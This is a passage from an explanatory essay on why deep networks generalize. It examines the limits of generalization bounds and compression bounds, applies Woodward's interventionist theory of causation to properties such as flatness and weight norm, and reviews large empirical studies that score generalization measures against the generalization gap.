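Noisy labels create a different obstacle. Suppose they make even the best possible classifier wrong on a fraction *q* of examples. A network that interpolates has a training error of 0 and a true error of at least *q*, so its generalization gap is at least *q*. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, no amount of data can bring a valid bound on the gap below *q*.

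With *q* = 10%, a bound of 10% would be far from the vacuous "at most 100%", but many bounds can't get that low. Bartlett and colleagues observe that a bound that assumes nothing about the input distribution must also hold when the test inputs are the training inputs with freshly drawn labels. If there are two labels and each is flipped with probability 10%, a network that has memorized the old labels disagrees with the new ones 18% of the time. Such a bound therefore can't go below 18% for this network, even if the network's error on new inputs is close to 10%.

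This argument gets weaker as label noise decreases. If the labels contain no mistakes and the class includes the true rule, the classical theory does show that the simplest interpolating function approaches zero error as the data grow. The argument is therefore weak for clean datasets, where the puzzle also arises.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general limit. It calls a bound uniformly tight if the bound is close to the true error for every combination of learning algorithm and data source. When a class of classifiers has a VC dimension of at least twice the number of training examples, no bound computed only from the training set, the learned classifier and the class can be uniformly tight.

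Suppose a network can label a large set of images in every possible way, and a coin toss decides the true label of each image. A learner sees at most half of the labels and returns a classifier that fits every label it saw. One learning algorithm may happen to favor the true labeling, so its error is zero. Another may choose at random among the labelings that fit, so it gets about half of the unseen images wrong, or roughly 25% or more of the whole set. The same training set and classifier could come from either algorithm, so any error estimate based on them alone must be off by about 12.5 percentage points or more for one of the two.

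Knowing the algorithm can make it easier to estimate true error. For example, if an algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same classifier, that classifier's training error is an excellent estimate of its true error. But Gastpar and colleagues also prove that if an algorithm learns certain tasks well, no estimate can be tight for that algorithm on all tasks. Their example is parity functions, which determine whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned one either matches the true one perfectly or does no better than guessing. When there are fewer examples than bits, the data are often not enough to tell which is the case.

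These theorems don't show that any particular bound is loose for a particular network trained on photographs, and Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may read the results differently. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound state which data or which algorithms it is meant for. This agrees with the example of the smooth and rough learners, in which accuracy depended on how well the learner matched the data. A bound that assumes nothing about either can't reflect that match.

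### Whether a tight bound explains

A test set makes it easy to get a tight bound. With 10,000 test images, the true error is, with 95% probability, at most 1.2 points above the measured error. For the small Inception network without regularizers, this gives an upper limit of about 15.5%. This limit rules out any higher error, so it has plenty of empirical content, but it doesn't explain why the network does well. Gastpar and colleagues call this a "post hoc measurement", and Dziugaite and colleagues call such a bound "essentially silent" as a theory. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, describes another very precise estimate, which uses unlabeled data and no measure of complexity.

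Compression bounds are a more serious candidate. They require someone to fix a code for describing networks before seeing the training data. If the code can describe the trained network in *L* bits, the simplest version of the bound adds √[(*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2*n*)] to the training error. Short descriptions are scarce, so a network with a short description is unlikely to fit the data by luck. For 50,000 examples, zero training error and δ = 5%, the formula gives these limits:

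| What the code describes | Bits | Upper limit on true error |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception network, 32 bits for each weight | 52,780,864 | 1,913% |
| Random CIFAR-10 labels, memorized perfectly | at least about 166,000 | at least 107% |
| A network compressed to 10,000 bits | 10,000 | 26% |
| A network compressed to 1,438 bits | 1,438 | 10% |

The row on random labels shows an advantage of this bound over VC dimension. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels encodes them, which typically takes at least 166,000 bits. The bound is therefore vacuous for random labels but can be informative for true ones, so it at least differs between the two runs of the random-label experiment.

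*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi et al., 2022) uses PAC-Bayes bounds, a broader family in which a prior, a probability distribution over networks chosen in advance, plays the role of the code. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), its method gave an upper limit of 40.9% on the error of MobileViT on ImageNet, where guessing has an error of 99.9%. But most bounds of this kind apply to a compressed or randomized version of the network. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that such changes help because they remove the equivalent of the noise weights in their example. If so, the bound may explain why the altered network generalizes without explaining why the original does. The 2025 paper gives non-vacuous bounds for unaltered trained networks.

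The strongest recent results are for language models. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a student model that trains on samples of its own text selected by a stronger teacher model. The code records only the teacher's selections, which take few bits when the two models make similar predictions, so its length doesn't depend directly on the number of weights. For models with billions of weights, this gives tighter bounds than earlier methods. The bounds also get tighter as models and datasets grow together, unlike the MNIST bounds, which grew with more data. At equal loss, larger models have shorter codes than smaller ones. This is good evidence for a tracking claim, although the bound applies to the student and not to the teacher, which learned from real data.

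It is harder to show that compressibility is *why* these models generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a compression bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to have short descriptions under the chosen prior. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this to the structure of real-world datasets, so part of the explanation comes from the data, not the bound. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), which gives bounds for optimized prompts, likewise notes that a prior that captures structure specific to the data can tighten a bound. A different code would also change the bound without changing the network's predictions, much as rescaling the weights did for the support vector machine.

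A compression bound also leaves out how training found the network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which extends these bounds to models trained on automatically checked answers, states that the bound depends only on the prior and the performance on the training data, and that the network can be chosen by any method. A network found by gradient descent would get the same bound as an identical one found by lucky guessing. Such a bound may help explain why a given network predicts well, but it can't explain why training arrived at it.

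Dziugaite and colleagues report two common defenses of vacuous bounds. One is that the constants in most bounds are larger than they need to be, and the other is that bounds are meant to identify qualitative patterns or inspire new algorithms. These defenses are reasonable, since a bound of 333% may still identify a quantity that matters, and classical theory guided practice for a long time. But shrinking the constants without a new proof turns the theorem into an empirical hypothesis. The claim that networks with smaller norms generalize better is also an empirical hypothesis, and experiments can refute either one. Lyle notes that existing bounds often rank models wrongly as well as being too loose, which counts against the qualitative defense. If a bound does rank models correctly, the remaining test is to change the quantity in its complexity term during training and see whether the error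 changes with it.

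## What it means to intervene on a training run

It is hard to test whether changing a network's norm or flatness changes its error, because nobody can change either one without changing the weights, and that usually changes other properties of the network too. Whether such an experiment could show that flatness causes generalization depends on what it means to change one variable at a time. James Woodward gave a precise answer in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, and philosophers have since argued about how it applies to variables that depend on each other by definition.

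### Woodward's conditions

If X causes Y, then changing X in the right way would change Y. The barometer shows why the way we change X matters. Turning the needle by hand doesn't cause a storm. But if an experimenter turns the needle down only when the air pressure is low, low readings will still go with storms, even though the needle has no effect on the weather. In a drug trial, giving patients a pill may help them recover even if the drug does nothing.

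The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, which Woodward wrote, lists four conditions that exclude such cases. For an action to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

- The action alone must determine X, overriding X's usual causes.
- It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as giving the pill does.
- It must not have a cause that affects Y by a route that bypasses X, as air pressure does when the experimenter consults it.
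- It must leave the other causes of Y as they were, except for those on the route from the action through X to Y.

X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The size of the effect is the difference in Y between two settings of X, and it can depend on background conditions, as the effect of a smooth learner depended on the data. The probability of Y when we *observe* that X is x can differ from its probability when we *set* X to x, as it does for the barometer and the storm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the first as P(Y | X = x) and the second as P(Y | do(X = x)).

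An intervention need not be feasible, but it has to make sense. Any real process that moved the moon might also disturb the oceans in some other way. We can still say that the moon's gravity causes the tides, because Newtonian physics lets us work out what would happen if only the moon's pull changed. But nobody has a coherent idea of what it would be to turn a raven into a kitten, so Woodward doubts that being a raven can be a cause.

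On this account, an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. It therefore needs a generalization that still holds under at least some interventions, a property Woodward calls invariance. "No man who takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant" is true, but it identifies no change in a man's pill-taking that would change the outcome. Woodward (2000) argues that invariance, unlike being a law of nature, comes in degrees, and that a generalization can be invariant in one domain and have exceptions outside it. A rule that relates learning rate to test error could explain differences in error among moderate learning rates even if it didn't hold at rates so high that training failed. According to *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, the explanatory value of a set of causal equations depends mainly on how invariant they are.

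### The causal graph of a training run

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A training run starts from four things the researcher chooses: the training data, the architecture, the hyperparameters (settings such as learning rate and batch size), and the random seed (which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples). Arrows run from all four to the final weights.

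The final weights then determine the network's norm, the complexity of the function it computes and, together with the training data, its flatness. These links hold by definition. For example, the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so it cannot change unless some weight changes. Lastly, the weights and the data distribution together determine the true error. The distribution therefore affects the true error in two ways, as the source of the training examples and of the new inputs.

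This graph has no separate arrow from flatness to error. With the training set held fixed, any action that changes flatness also changes the weights, which determine the error. Under a strict reading of the second condition, nobody could intervene on flatness, so flatness could not cause anything. The same would be true of the norm and simplicity.

Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that surgical intervention on a deep network's individual nodes is probably impossible, because the value of each node is entangled with the values of all the others. This seems wrong for the weights, at least, because they are numbers in a file and a researcher can overwrite one without changing the others. The outputs of later units will change, but the fourth condition allows this because those outputs lie on the route from the weight to the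 network's answer. Grimsley also describes experiments in which researchers scrambled or deleted the weights of one component, and accepts that interventions on that component are possible.

In some ways, training runs are easier to experiment on than patients. Baetu explains in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice* that most biomedical experiments compare a treated group with an untreated group that is as similar as possible. A researcher can repeat a training run and change only the data, the seed or one setting. Properties like flatness are harder to intervene on because they summarize millions of weights in one number.

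### Ambiguous and fat-handed interventions

Medicine has a simpler case of the same problem. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who find that high total cholesterol correlates with heart disease and recommend lowering it. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, HDL and LDL. In their first hypothetical case, HDL prevents heart disease and LDL causes it. In the second, only the total affects heart disease.

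| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease, first case | Risk of heart disease, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In the first case, it is unclear how a medium total would affect a patient's risk. Spirtes and Scheines assume proportions of high and low levels that give the population an average risk of about 48%. A treatment that produces a medium total could lower this to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on which kind of cholesterol it leaves high. They call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomized trial of one drug would give a single answer and would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total might move the risk in the opposite direction.

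In the second case, any treatment that produces a medium total cholesterol leads to a 30% risk of heart disease, so the total has a determinate effect on heart disease. Its effect on another disease may still be ambiguous. Spirtes and Scheines include a disease whose risk is 20% when HDL is low and 90% when it is high, so the risk depends on how a treatment changes the total.

A vast number of weight settings have the same flatness. For flatness to have a determinate effect on error, all of them would have to generalize equally well, given the same architecture, data and training error. No other property of the weights would then help predict error among networks of equal flatness, and researchers can check this without intervening. Likewise, in the second cholesterol case, someone who knows the total learns nothing more about heart disease from the separate levels. Probably no measure passes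 this test exactly, but flatness could still have a roughly determinate effect over the limited range of networks that ordinary training produces, which would be a modest degree of invariance.

Another problem is that an intervention may be "fat-handed", meaning that it changes several variables at once. Training with smaller batches may lead to a flatter minimum, but it also makes each step noisier and may change the norm. If the error falls, any of these changes could be responsible. If smaller batches lowered the error by one route and raised it by the same amount by another, the error would not change, even though both effects were real. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore distinguishes a total cause, which changes the outcome when everything downstream is free to respond, from a direct cause, which changes it even when the experimenter holds all the other variables fixed.

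### Variables linked by definition

Some fat-handedness is avoidable. For example, a researcher could look for two networks that differ in flatness but have the same norm. But once the architecture and training data are fixed, the weights determine flatness, so two networks that differ in flatness must also differ in their weights.

Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* uses the example of minds and brains to show how much trouble this causes for Woodward's original conditions. If every change in a decision requires a change in the brain, nobody can alter the decision while holding the brain state fixed. The original conditions then imply that decisions never cause bodily movements, whatever the experimental results.

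Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that the argument is mistaken about what to hold fixed. Researchers don't test the effect of total cholesterol by trying to change the total while holding both HDL and LDL constant, or test a drug by trying to give it without its chemical ingredients. He amended the conditions so that an experimenter need not hold fixed the variables that define X or that make up its physical basis. He still defends this view in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), where he argues that the lower-level state is not a confounder.

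The amendment removes the obstacle to intervening on flatness by exempting the weights. But experimenters must still hold fixed other variables that merely correlate with X and Y. The norm seems to be one of these, since it is not part of the definition of flatness, and simplicity seems to be another. A fair test of flatness would compare networks that differ in flatness but are alike in norm, simplicity and training error. Such networks may well exist, since there are millions of weights to adjust and only a few quantities to match, but finding them could be hard.

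Baumgartner objects that the amendment can't distinguish a decision that helps to cause an action from one that merely accompanies the brain state that does. Every possible experiment would give the same result on both hypotheses, but the amended account always favors the first. He accepts, however, that variables linked by definition don't raise this problem. Total cholesterol is just HDL and LDL taken together, so the question of whether it has causal powers of its own doesn't arise. The same is true of flatness and norm, so his objection has little force here.

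Baetu's objection is more of a problem. An experiment that changes two things at once can't show which one mattered, and declaring one exempt adds no evidence. Baetu points out that one could define "total cholesterol" as half the LDL plus a quarter of the HDL, and this quantity would also have an "effect" on heart disease. Researchers can likewise invent as many formulas as they like for reducing a network's weights to a single number, and many of these numbers will change whenever a useful one does.

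Woodward's account offers limited help in choosing which variables to use. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues that it lacks effective constraints on that choice, and so gives no good reason to prefer an abstract explanation to a detailed one. A list of all of a network's weights would let us answer more what-if questions about it than its flatness would. Using flatness could still be justified if its effect on the error were determinate, meaning that the details it leaves out make no difference to the error.

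### Rescaling a support vector machine

The norm of a support vector machine's weights is a good test case because we can calculate what each intervention would do. Like Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier, the machine predicts the label from the sign of a weighted total. Training picks the smallest-norm weights that make this total at least 1 in the direction of the correct label for every training example. The bound that Dziugaite and colleagues discuss is of order ρ‖*w*‖/*n*, where ‖*w*‖ is the norm of the learned weights, *n* is the number of training examples and ρ is the greatest length an input can have. The bound may match the actual error even though, as we saw, rescaling the finished weights changes the bound but not the error.

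An example with two input numbers shows how much depends on the way the norm changes. Suppose the training set has two points, (2, 0) with the label +1 and (−2, 0) with the label −1. The training rule then gives the weights (0.5, 0). Suppose also that the true label depends only on the sign of the first number, and that new inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Here are two ways to raise the norm from 0.5 to 1.3:

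| Weights | How they came about | Norm | Distance from boundary to nearest training point | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | Training rule | 0.5 | 2 | 0% |
| (1.3, 0) | Multiplying both weights by 2.6 | 1.3 | 2 | 0% |
| (0.5, 1.2) | Raising the second weight | 1.3 | 0.77 | 37% |

All three classifiers fit the training data perfectly. Multiplying both weights by the same factor changes only the norm and leaves the error unchanged. Raising only the second weight also tilts the boundary, which causes the errors. Setting the norm to 1.3 is therefore ambiguous, like setting total cholesterol to medium.

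The distance to the nearest training point looks like a better candidate for a cause, since it is 2 for both good classifiers and 0.77 for the bad one, though its effect depends on the data. If the true rule had been the sign of 0.5 times the first number plus 1.2 times the second, the tilted classifier would have made no mistakes and the other two would have been wrong 37% of the time.

Changing the norm *during* training may give a different result. A penalty on large weights, for instance, can change their direction as well as their length, so the error may change too. A change in error would not show that the norm was responsible, because the intervention was fat-handed, meaning that it changed more than the norm. Multiplying the finished weights changes only their length, and this has no effect on the error.

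The norm of a deep network's weights partway through training may matter because training continues from there. Adding the step (0, 1) to the weights (1, 0) turns them by 45 degrees, while adding it to (10, 0) turns them by less than 6 degrees. The norm halfway through a run could therefore affect the final error even if the norm of the finished network had no effect. Dziugaite and colleagues suggest that intervening on the path the weights take during training might help isolate the role of implicit bias, but they did not do this in their experiments.

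Flatness has a similar problem. In ReLU networks, a common type whose units output zero for negative inputs, rescaling the weights can change the flatness without changing any prediction.

### What a researcher can set

| Variable | How a researcher can change it | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, hyperparameters, seed | Directly, before training | The final weights and whatever depends on them |
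| Architecture | Directly, before training | The number or arrangement of the weights, so that norms may no longer be comparable |
| Final weights | Directly, by editing the finished network | Usually norm, flatness and predictions together |
| Norm, flatness, complexity | Only through the weights | Other properties of the weights, unless the researcher takes care to match them |
| True error | Only through the weights or the data distribution | Depends on the method |

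Editing the finished weights is a "hard" intervention, because it overrides everything training did. A "soft" intervention adds an influence and leaves the existing ones in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an experiment that gives people random amounts of income on top of what they already earn. Adding a sharpness penalty to the training loss is also soft, because the data, the seed and the optimizer still help determine how flat the minimum is.

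*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why such penalties are hard to interpret. The penalty may make training more difficult, so that the measure doesn't improve and the experiment can't be used to judge the measure's effect. The optimizer's implicit bias may also already be improving the measure, so a penalty could fail to reduce the error even though the measure matters.

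Geneticists face a similar problem when they switch off a gene and a backup gene sometimes takes over, so that nothing seems to change. They can disable the backup first and then vary the gene they are studying. But as Jiang and colleagues point out, nobody can simply turn off an optimizer's implicit bias. Guess and check avoids gradient descent, but it may introduce a bias of its own.

"Flatness causes generalization" could be a causal claim or a constitutive one, meaning a claim about what something consists of. The link between the weights and flatness is constitutive, since flatness is a function of the weights and the training loss. True error is also a function, of the weights and the data distribution. But the trained network's wrong answers on new images are events that happen after training, and the weights are among their causes. The claim about flatness is causal if it means that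 changing the weights to flatten the minimum, while holding properties such as the norm fixed, would lead to fewer wrong answers. It also has to specify the range of changes over which this is true. If some ways of flattening the minimum reduce the error and others don't, flatness is at best a marker for whatever property of the weights makes the difference.

Experiments alone may not settle whether the relation is causal or constitutive. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) observes that the interventions that reveal causal relations look much like those that reveal constitutive ones. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the two variables can vary independently. Baumgartner describes a requirement of this kind, independent fixability, which says that it must be possible to set each variable in a causal model to any of its values, whatever the values of the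 others. Suppose someone proved that, for some definition of flatness, a network is flat if and only if its generalization gap is small. Flatness would then be an excellent predictor of the gap, but the proof would count against a causal reading, because no intervention could change one without the other.

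## Large studies that look for causes among generalization measures

Flatness and norm are hard to change in isolation, so most of the evidence about them comes from less direct experiments. Researchers train thousands of networks with systematically varied hyperparameters and check which generalization measures rise and fall with the generalization gap. But a hyperparameter can confound this comparison by changing both the measure and the gap.

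### Three ways to score a measure

Jiang and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay, depth, width and optimizer. That makes 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They computed about 40 measures for each network.

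The study stopped training each network when it reached a fixed training loss. If training had stopped after a fixed number of steps, networks that learned faster would have fitted the data more closely, and the training loss alone would have predicted the generalization gap. The study left out data augmentation for a similar reason. Networks trained with it generalize better but often can't fit the training images completely, so any measure that reflects the training loss would look predictive.

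Their simplest score is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Each pair of networks scores +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. τ is the average over all pairs. If 80% of pairs score +1 and 20% score −1, τ is 0.6.

A measure can do well on this score without being related to the cause of generalization. Jiang and colleagues imagined a measure that encodes a network's depth and is otherwise random. Because deeper networks had smaller generalization gaps in this study, that measure would have a τ of 0.362.

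Their second score, Ψ, corrects for this by considering one hyperparameter at a time. For each of the seven hyperparameters, they computed τ within every group of three networks that differ only in that hyperparameter, then averaged over the groups. Ψ is the average of the seven results. The depth measure does well for depth and no better than chance for the other six, so its Ψ is only 0.11.

A high Ψ still leaves two possibilities. A higher learning rate may make a network flatter, and the flatness may then reduce the gap. Or the learning rate may do both separately. If the flatness matters, it should help to predict the gap even when we already know the learning rate. The third score tests this with conditional mutual information:

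score = the minimum, over sets *S* of at most two hyperparameters, of *I*(*V*μ ; *V*g | *S*) / *H*(*V*g | *S*)

For a pair of networks, *V*μ indicates which has the higher measure and *V*g indicates which has the larger gap. *H* is the uncertainty about *V*g when we know the hyperparameters in *S* for both networks, and *I* is how much of that uncertainty *V*μ removes. The score is 0 if *V*μ removes none of the uncertainty and 1 if it removes all of it.

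| Measure | τ | Ψ | Mutual information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| Bound that combines sharpness and norm | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.022 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0 |
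| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.013 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |
| For comparison: true gap plus noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |
| For comparison: true gap plus noise of 5 points | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.050 |

The best measure depends on how far the weights can shift, each in proportion to its size, before the training error reaches 10% in the worst case. Sharp networks tolerate only small shifts. The measure's Ψ was almost the same on SVHN, at 0.517. On CIFAR-10 the measure did better than the true gap with 2 points of noise added, but on the mutual information score it only matched the true gap with 5 points of noise.

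Path norm is computed by multiplying the squared weights along each path from input to output, adding up the products and taking the square root. The spectral bound is based on the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch its input, multiplied across all layers. This bound should be small for networks that generalize well, but it changed in the wrong direction for all seven hyperparameters, most strongly for depth.

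The third score uses mutual information, which ignores the direction of a relationship, so the spectral bound does well on it. A version of the bound that uses the distance from the starting weights scores 0.056, slightly higher than the best sharpness measure, although its Ψ is −0.508. The top score on the test that comes closest to looking for causes therefore belongs to a measure whose correlation with generalization is the opposite of what its theory predicts.

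### What the independence test leaves open

Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the third score controls for confounding by only two hyperparameters. The other five can still change both the measure and the gap.

A measure can score perfectly without having any effect on generalization, as a made-up example shows. Suppose only depth, learning rate and weight decay affect the generalization gap. Each has a good value and a bad one, and each bad value adds 5 points to the gap. Suppose also that our measure is the number of bad values. If we fix any two hyperparameters, changing the third changes the count and the gap together, so the measure gets a perfect score of 1 and a perfect Ψ. But the count only summarizes the settings, and writing down a different number would not change any network's predictions.

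Conditioning on all the hyperparameters does not solve the problem. With one network for each combination, the full settings of two networks already determine which has the larger gap, so there is no uncertainty for a measure to reduce. Jiang and colleagues knew of this limit and described their scores as only a small step toward finding causes. The test was still influential. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, made it the only criterion for ranking entries in a contest to predict generalization, often with a cap on the number of hyperparameters for practical reasons.

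Random seeds partly solve this problem, because networks with identical hyperparameters still differ a little if they start from different weights. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, used this variation to test a measure called persistent-homology dimension. After a network converged, they trained it for 5,000 more steps and recorded the weights at each step. The dimension describes how tangled the path traced by these weights is. To estimate it, one joins a sample of the recorded points with the shortest possible set of lines and measures how fast the total length grows with the sample size. A smooth curve has a dimension of 1, and a more tangled path has a higher one. Earlier theorems had linked a low dimension to a small generalization gap.

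Tan and colleagues varied only learning rate and batch size, with six values of each. For a five-layer network on MNIST, the dimension correlated with the gap (τ = 0.50), but the learning rate divided by the batch size, which is known before training, correlated more strongly (τ = −0.84). They then controlled for the learning rate within each batch size. The correlation between the dimension and the gap remained at the smallest batch size, but at the other five it was between −0.08 and 0.22, too small to distinguish from zero. More of the correlation remained in a seven-layer network.

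They also ran a conditional independence test that held both hyperparameters fixed, so only the seeds varied. In 20 of 24 tests on MNIST, they found no clear dependence between dimension and gap. This doesn't prove independence, since a small effect could go undetected. On a dataset of California house prices, most tests did find dependence, but often in the wrong direction. One version of the dimension had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the gap across all the five-layer networks, but the correlation was −0.67 at a batch size of 99 with the effect of the learning rate removed.

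Even a dependence in the right direction would not show that dimension causes the gap, because changing the seed changes all of a network's weights and could affect dimension and gap separately. Tan and colleagues ran a more direct experiment by changing the starting point. They trained networks first on random labels and then on the true ones, which produces networks that fit the data but generalize poorly. The dimension should have been higher for these networks. It was higher for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, but lower for another convolutional network on the same images and for the five-layer network on MNIST.

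### The worst case instead of the average

A measure can also have a high average despite failing on one hyperparameter. If it ranks networks perfectly for six hyperparameters and exactly backwards for the seventh, its Ψ is 5/7, or 0.71, higher than any value in the table. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore scored each measure by its worst result.

They trained 10,000 networks, ten for each combination of five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training set sizes and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each comparison is between two settings that differ in one respect, such as a depth of 3 or 4 blocks. With ten networks per setting, each comparison has 100 pairs, and the sign-error is the share of pairs that a measure ranks wrongly. They discarded pairs whose test errors were too close to rank reliably. In total, they evaluated 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs.

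Judged by their worst comparisons, none of the 24 measures was more reliable than a coin flip. Each ranked every pair wrongly in at least one comparison, while a coin flip would have a sign-error of about 50% in every comparison.

The failures were not evenly spread:

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly predicted that more data would reduce the gap. Some norm-based ones failed, mainly for shallow, narrow networks.
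- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons. One flatness measure did well when depth rose from 3 to 4 blocks and failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
- **Width.** Every measure failed badly in some comparison, but width hardly affected the gap. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference large enough to use.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

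Some of these results conflict with the earlier study, in which several measures predicted the effect of depth well. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Dziugaite and colleagues, no measure predicted its effect much better than chance, even on average. Most of the earlier networks used dropout and none of the later ones did, so a measure's success may depend on a setting unrelated to the hyperparameter under study.

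### Fragile measures

A measure may change in the right direction but by far too much. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call a measure fragile if its value or trend changes greatly after small changes to training that barely affect the network's performance.

Their main example is path norm, one of the better measures in both earlier studies. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on growing numbers of clothing pictures from the FashionMNIST dataset. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another common optimizer, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it again started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error was similar in all three cases.

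A bound that combines flatness and norm was less sensitive to the optimizer, but for a given optimizer it had nearly the same value on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks made far more errors on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis found a similar fault in the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. The part of these bounds that reflects complexity barely changed as the training set grew. The bounds were tight mainly because they included the compressed network's training error, which was large and close to its test error.

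One bound did rank the three datasets correctly. It depends on how likely random weights are to fit the training data, so it can't reflect any effect of the optimizer.

Zhang and Louis agree that a good measure should respond to the optimizer, which helps determine the solution training finds, but only when the network's predictions change too. They prove that, for networks whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of their weights, two different training schedules can produce the same function at every step while the weights grow far larger under one of them. This is like rescaling a support vector machine, except that it happens throughout training. Any measure that grows with the weights will then differ enormously between the two schedules, even though the error is the same.

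The path norm example is weaker evidence, because the three networks may compute different functions. A higher path norm could increase the error while something else about Adam reduces it by a similar amount. It would be quite a coincidence for the two effects to cancel over so many orders of magnitude, but similar test errors don't rule it out.

### Two measures instead of one

If several properties matter, a single number may not track the gap. Jiang and colleagues tested bounds that combine sharpness with norm, but the best had a Ψ of only 0.398, and removing the norm made little difference. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the formulas were the problem.

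They kept flatness and complexity as separate numbers. If one network is both flatter and less complex than another, it should have the smaller generalization gap. They counted how often this prediction failed and ignored pairs in which one network was flatter but more complex, since the theory makes no prediction for those pairs without a formula for combining the two numbers. Random guessing would fail about 50% of the time.

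They tried all 16 combinations of four sharpness measures and four complexity measures, and the table gives failure rates for three. In the table, sharpness is the average rise in training loss when each weight changes by a random amount proportional to its size. The changes are either extremely small or typically about half the weight's size. The function norm is the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of examples.

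| Networks | Tiny changes, weight norm | Large changes, weight norm | Large changes, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 without batch normalization | 49.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Vision transformer | 39.8% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| Several architectures pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| WideResNet without batch normalization | 51.0% | 40.0% | 31.3% |

The results are much better than the earlier studies would suggest. They also show that "sharpness" can be a good or a bad predictor depending on how far from the minimum it is measured. But no combination worked well for WideResNet without batch normalization, a step that keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether that case needs better measures or a third factor.

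The low failure rates aren't good evidence of causes. The networks in each group differ in their hyperparameters, and the failure rate doesn't hold any of these fixed, so it is open to the same confounding as τ.

The other reason is that Cheng and colleagues define the gap as a difference in *loss*, not error. Loss depends on how confident a network is as well as on whether it is right. If a network choosing between two answers favors the wrong one by 2 units, its loss is about 2.1. Multiplying all its outputs by ten leaves its answer unchanged but raises the loss to about 20 and increases the function norm tenfold. Part of the link between function norm and the gap may therefore come from the scale of the outputs, and the link could be weaker if the gap were measured in error.

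Cheng and colleagues distinguish explaining generalization from improving it. They note that weight decay often improves test performance, even though the norm of the weights isn't always a reliable guide to which networks generalize. They say a measure has explanatory power if it consistently correlates with the generalization gap across many trained networks. On Woodward's account, such a correlation shows that the measure predicts the gap, not that it explains it. An experiment that penalizes the norm during training is closer to a test of explanation, though the penalty may change other things as well.

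### Whether success in every setting is too much to ask

The worst-case standard scores a measure that fails in one comparison out of thousands as badly as one that fails in all of them. That seems too harsh for an explanation, which on Woodward's account can hold in one domain and fail in another. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that "useful theories must necessarily have limited scope", and they use the failures to find out where each measure works. When they looked at SVHN alone, for example, path norm correctly predicted the effect of depth in every comparison.

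A real cause can also fail the test. Suppose that making a network deeper makes it flatter, which reduces the gap by 1 point, but also increases the gap by 3 points in some other way. The flatter network then has the larger gap, so flatness predicts the wrong ranking. A sign-error of 100% therefore refutes the claim that flatness alone determines which network generalizes better, but flatness could still be one cause among several.

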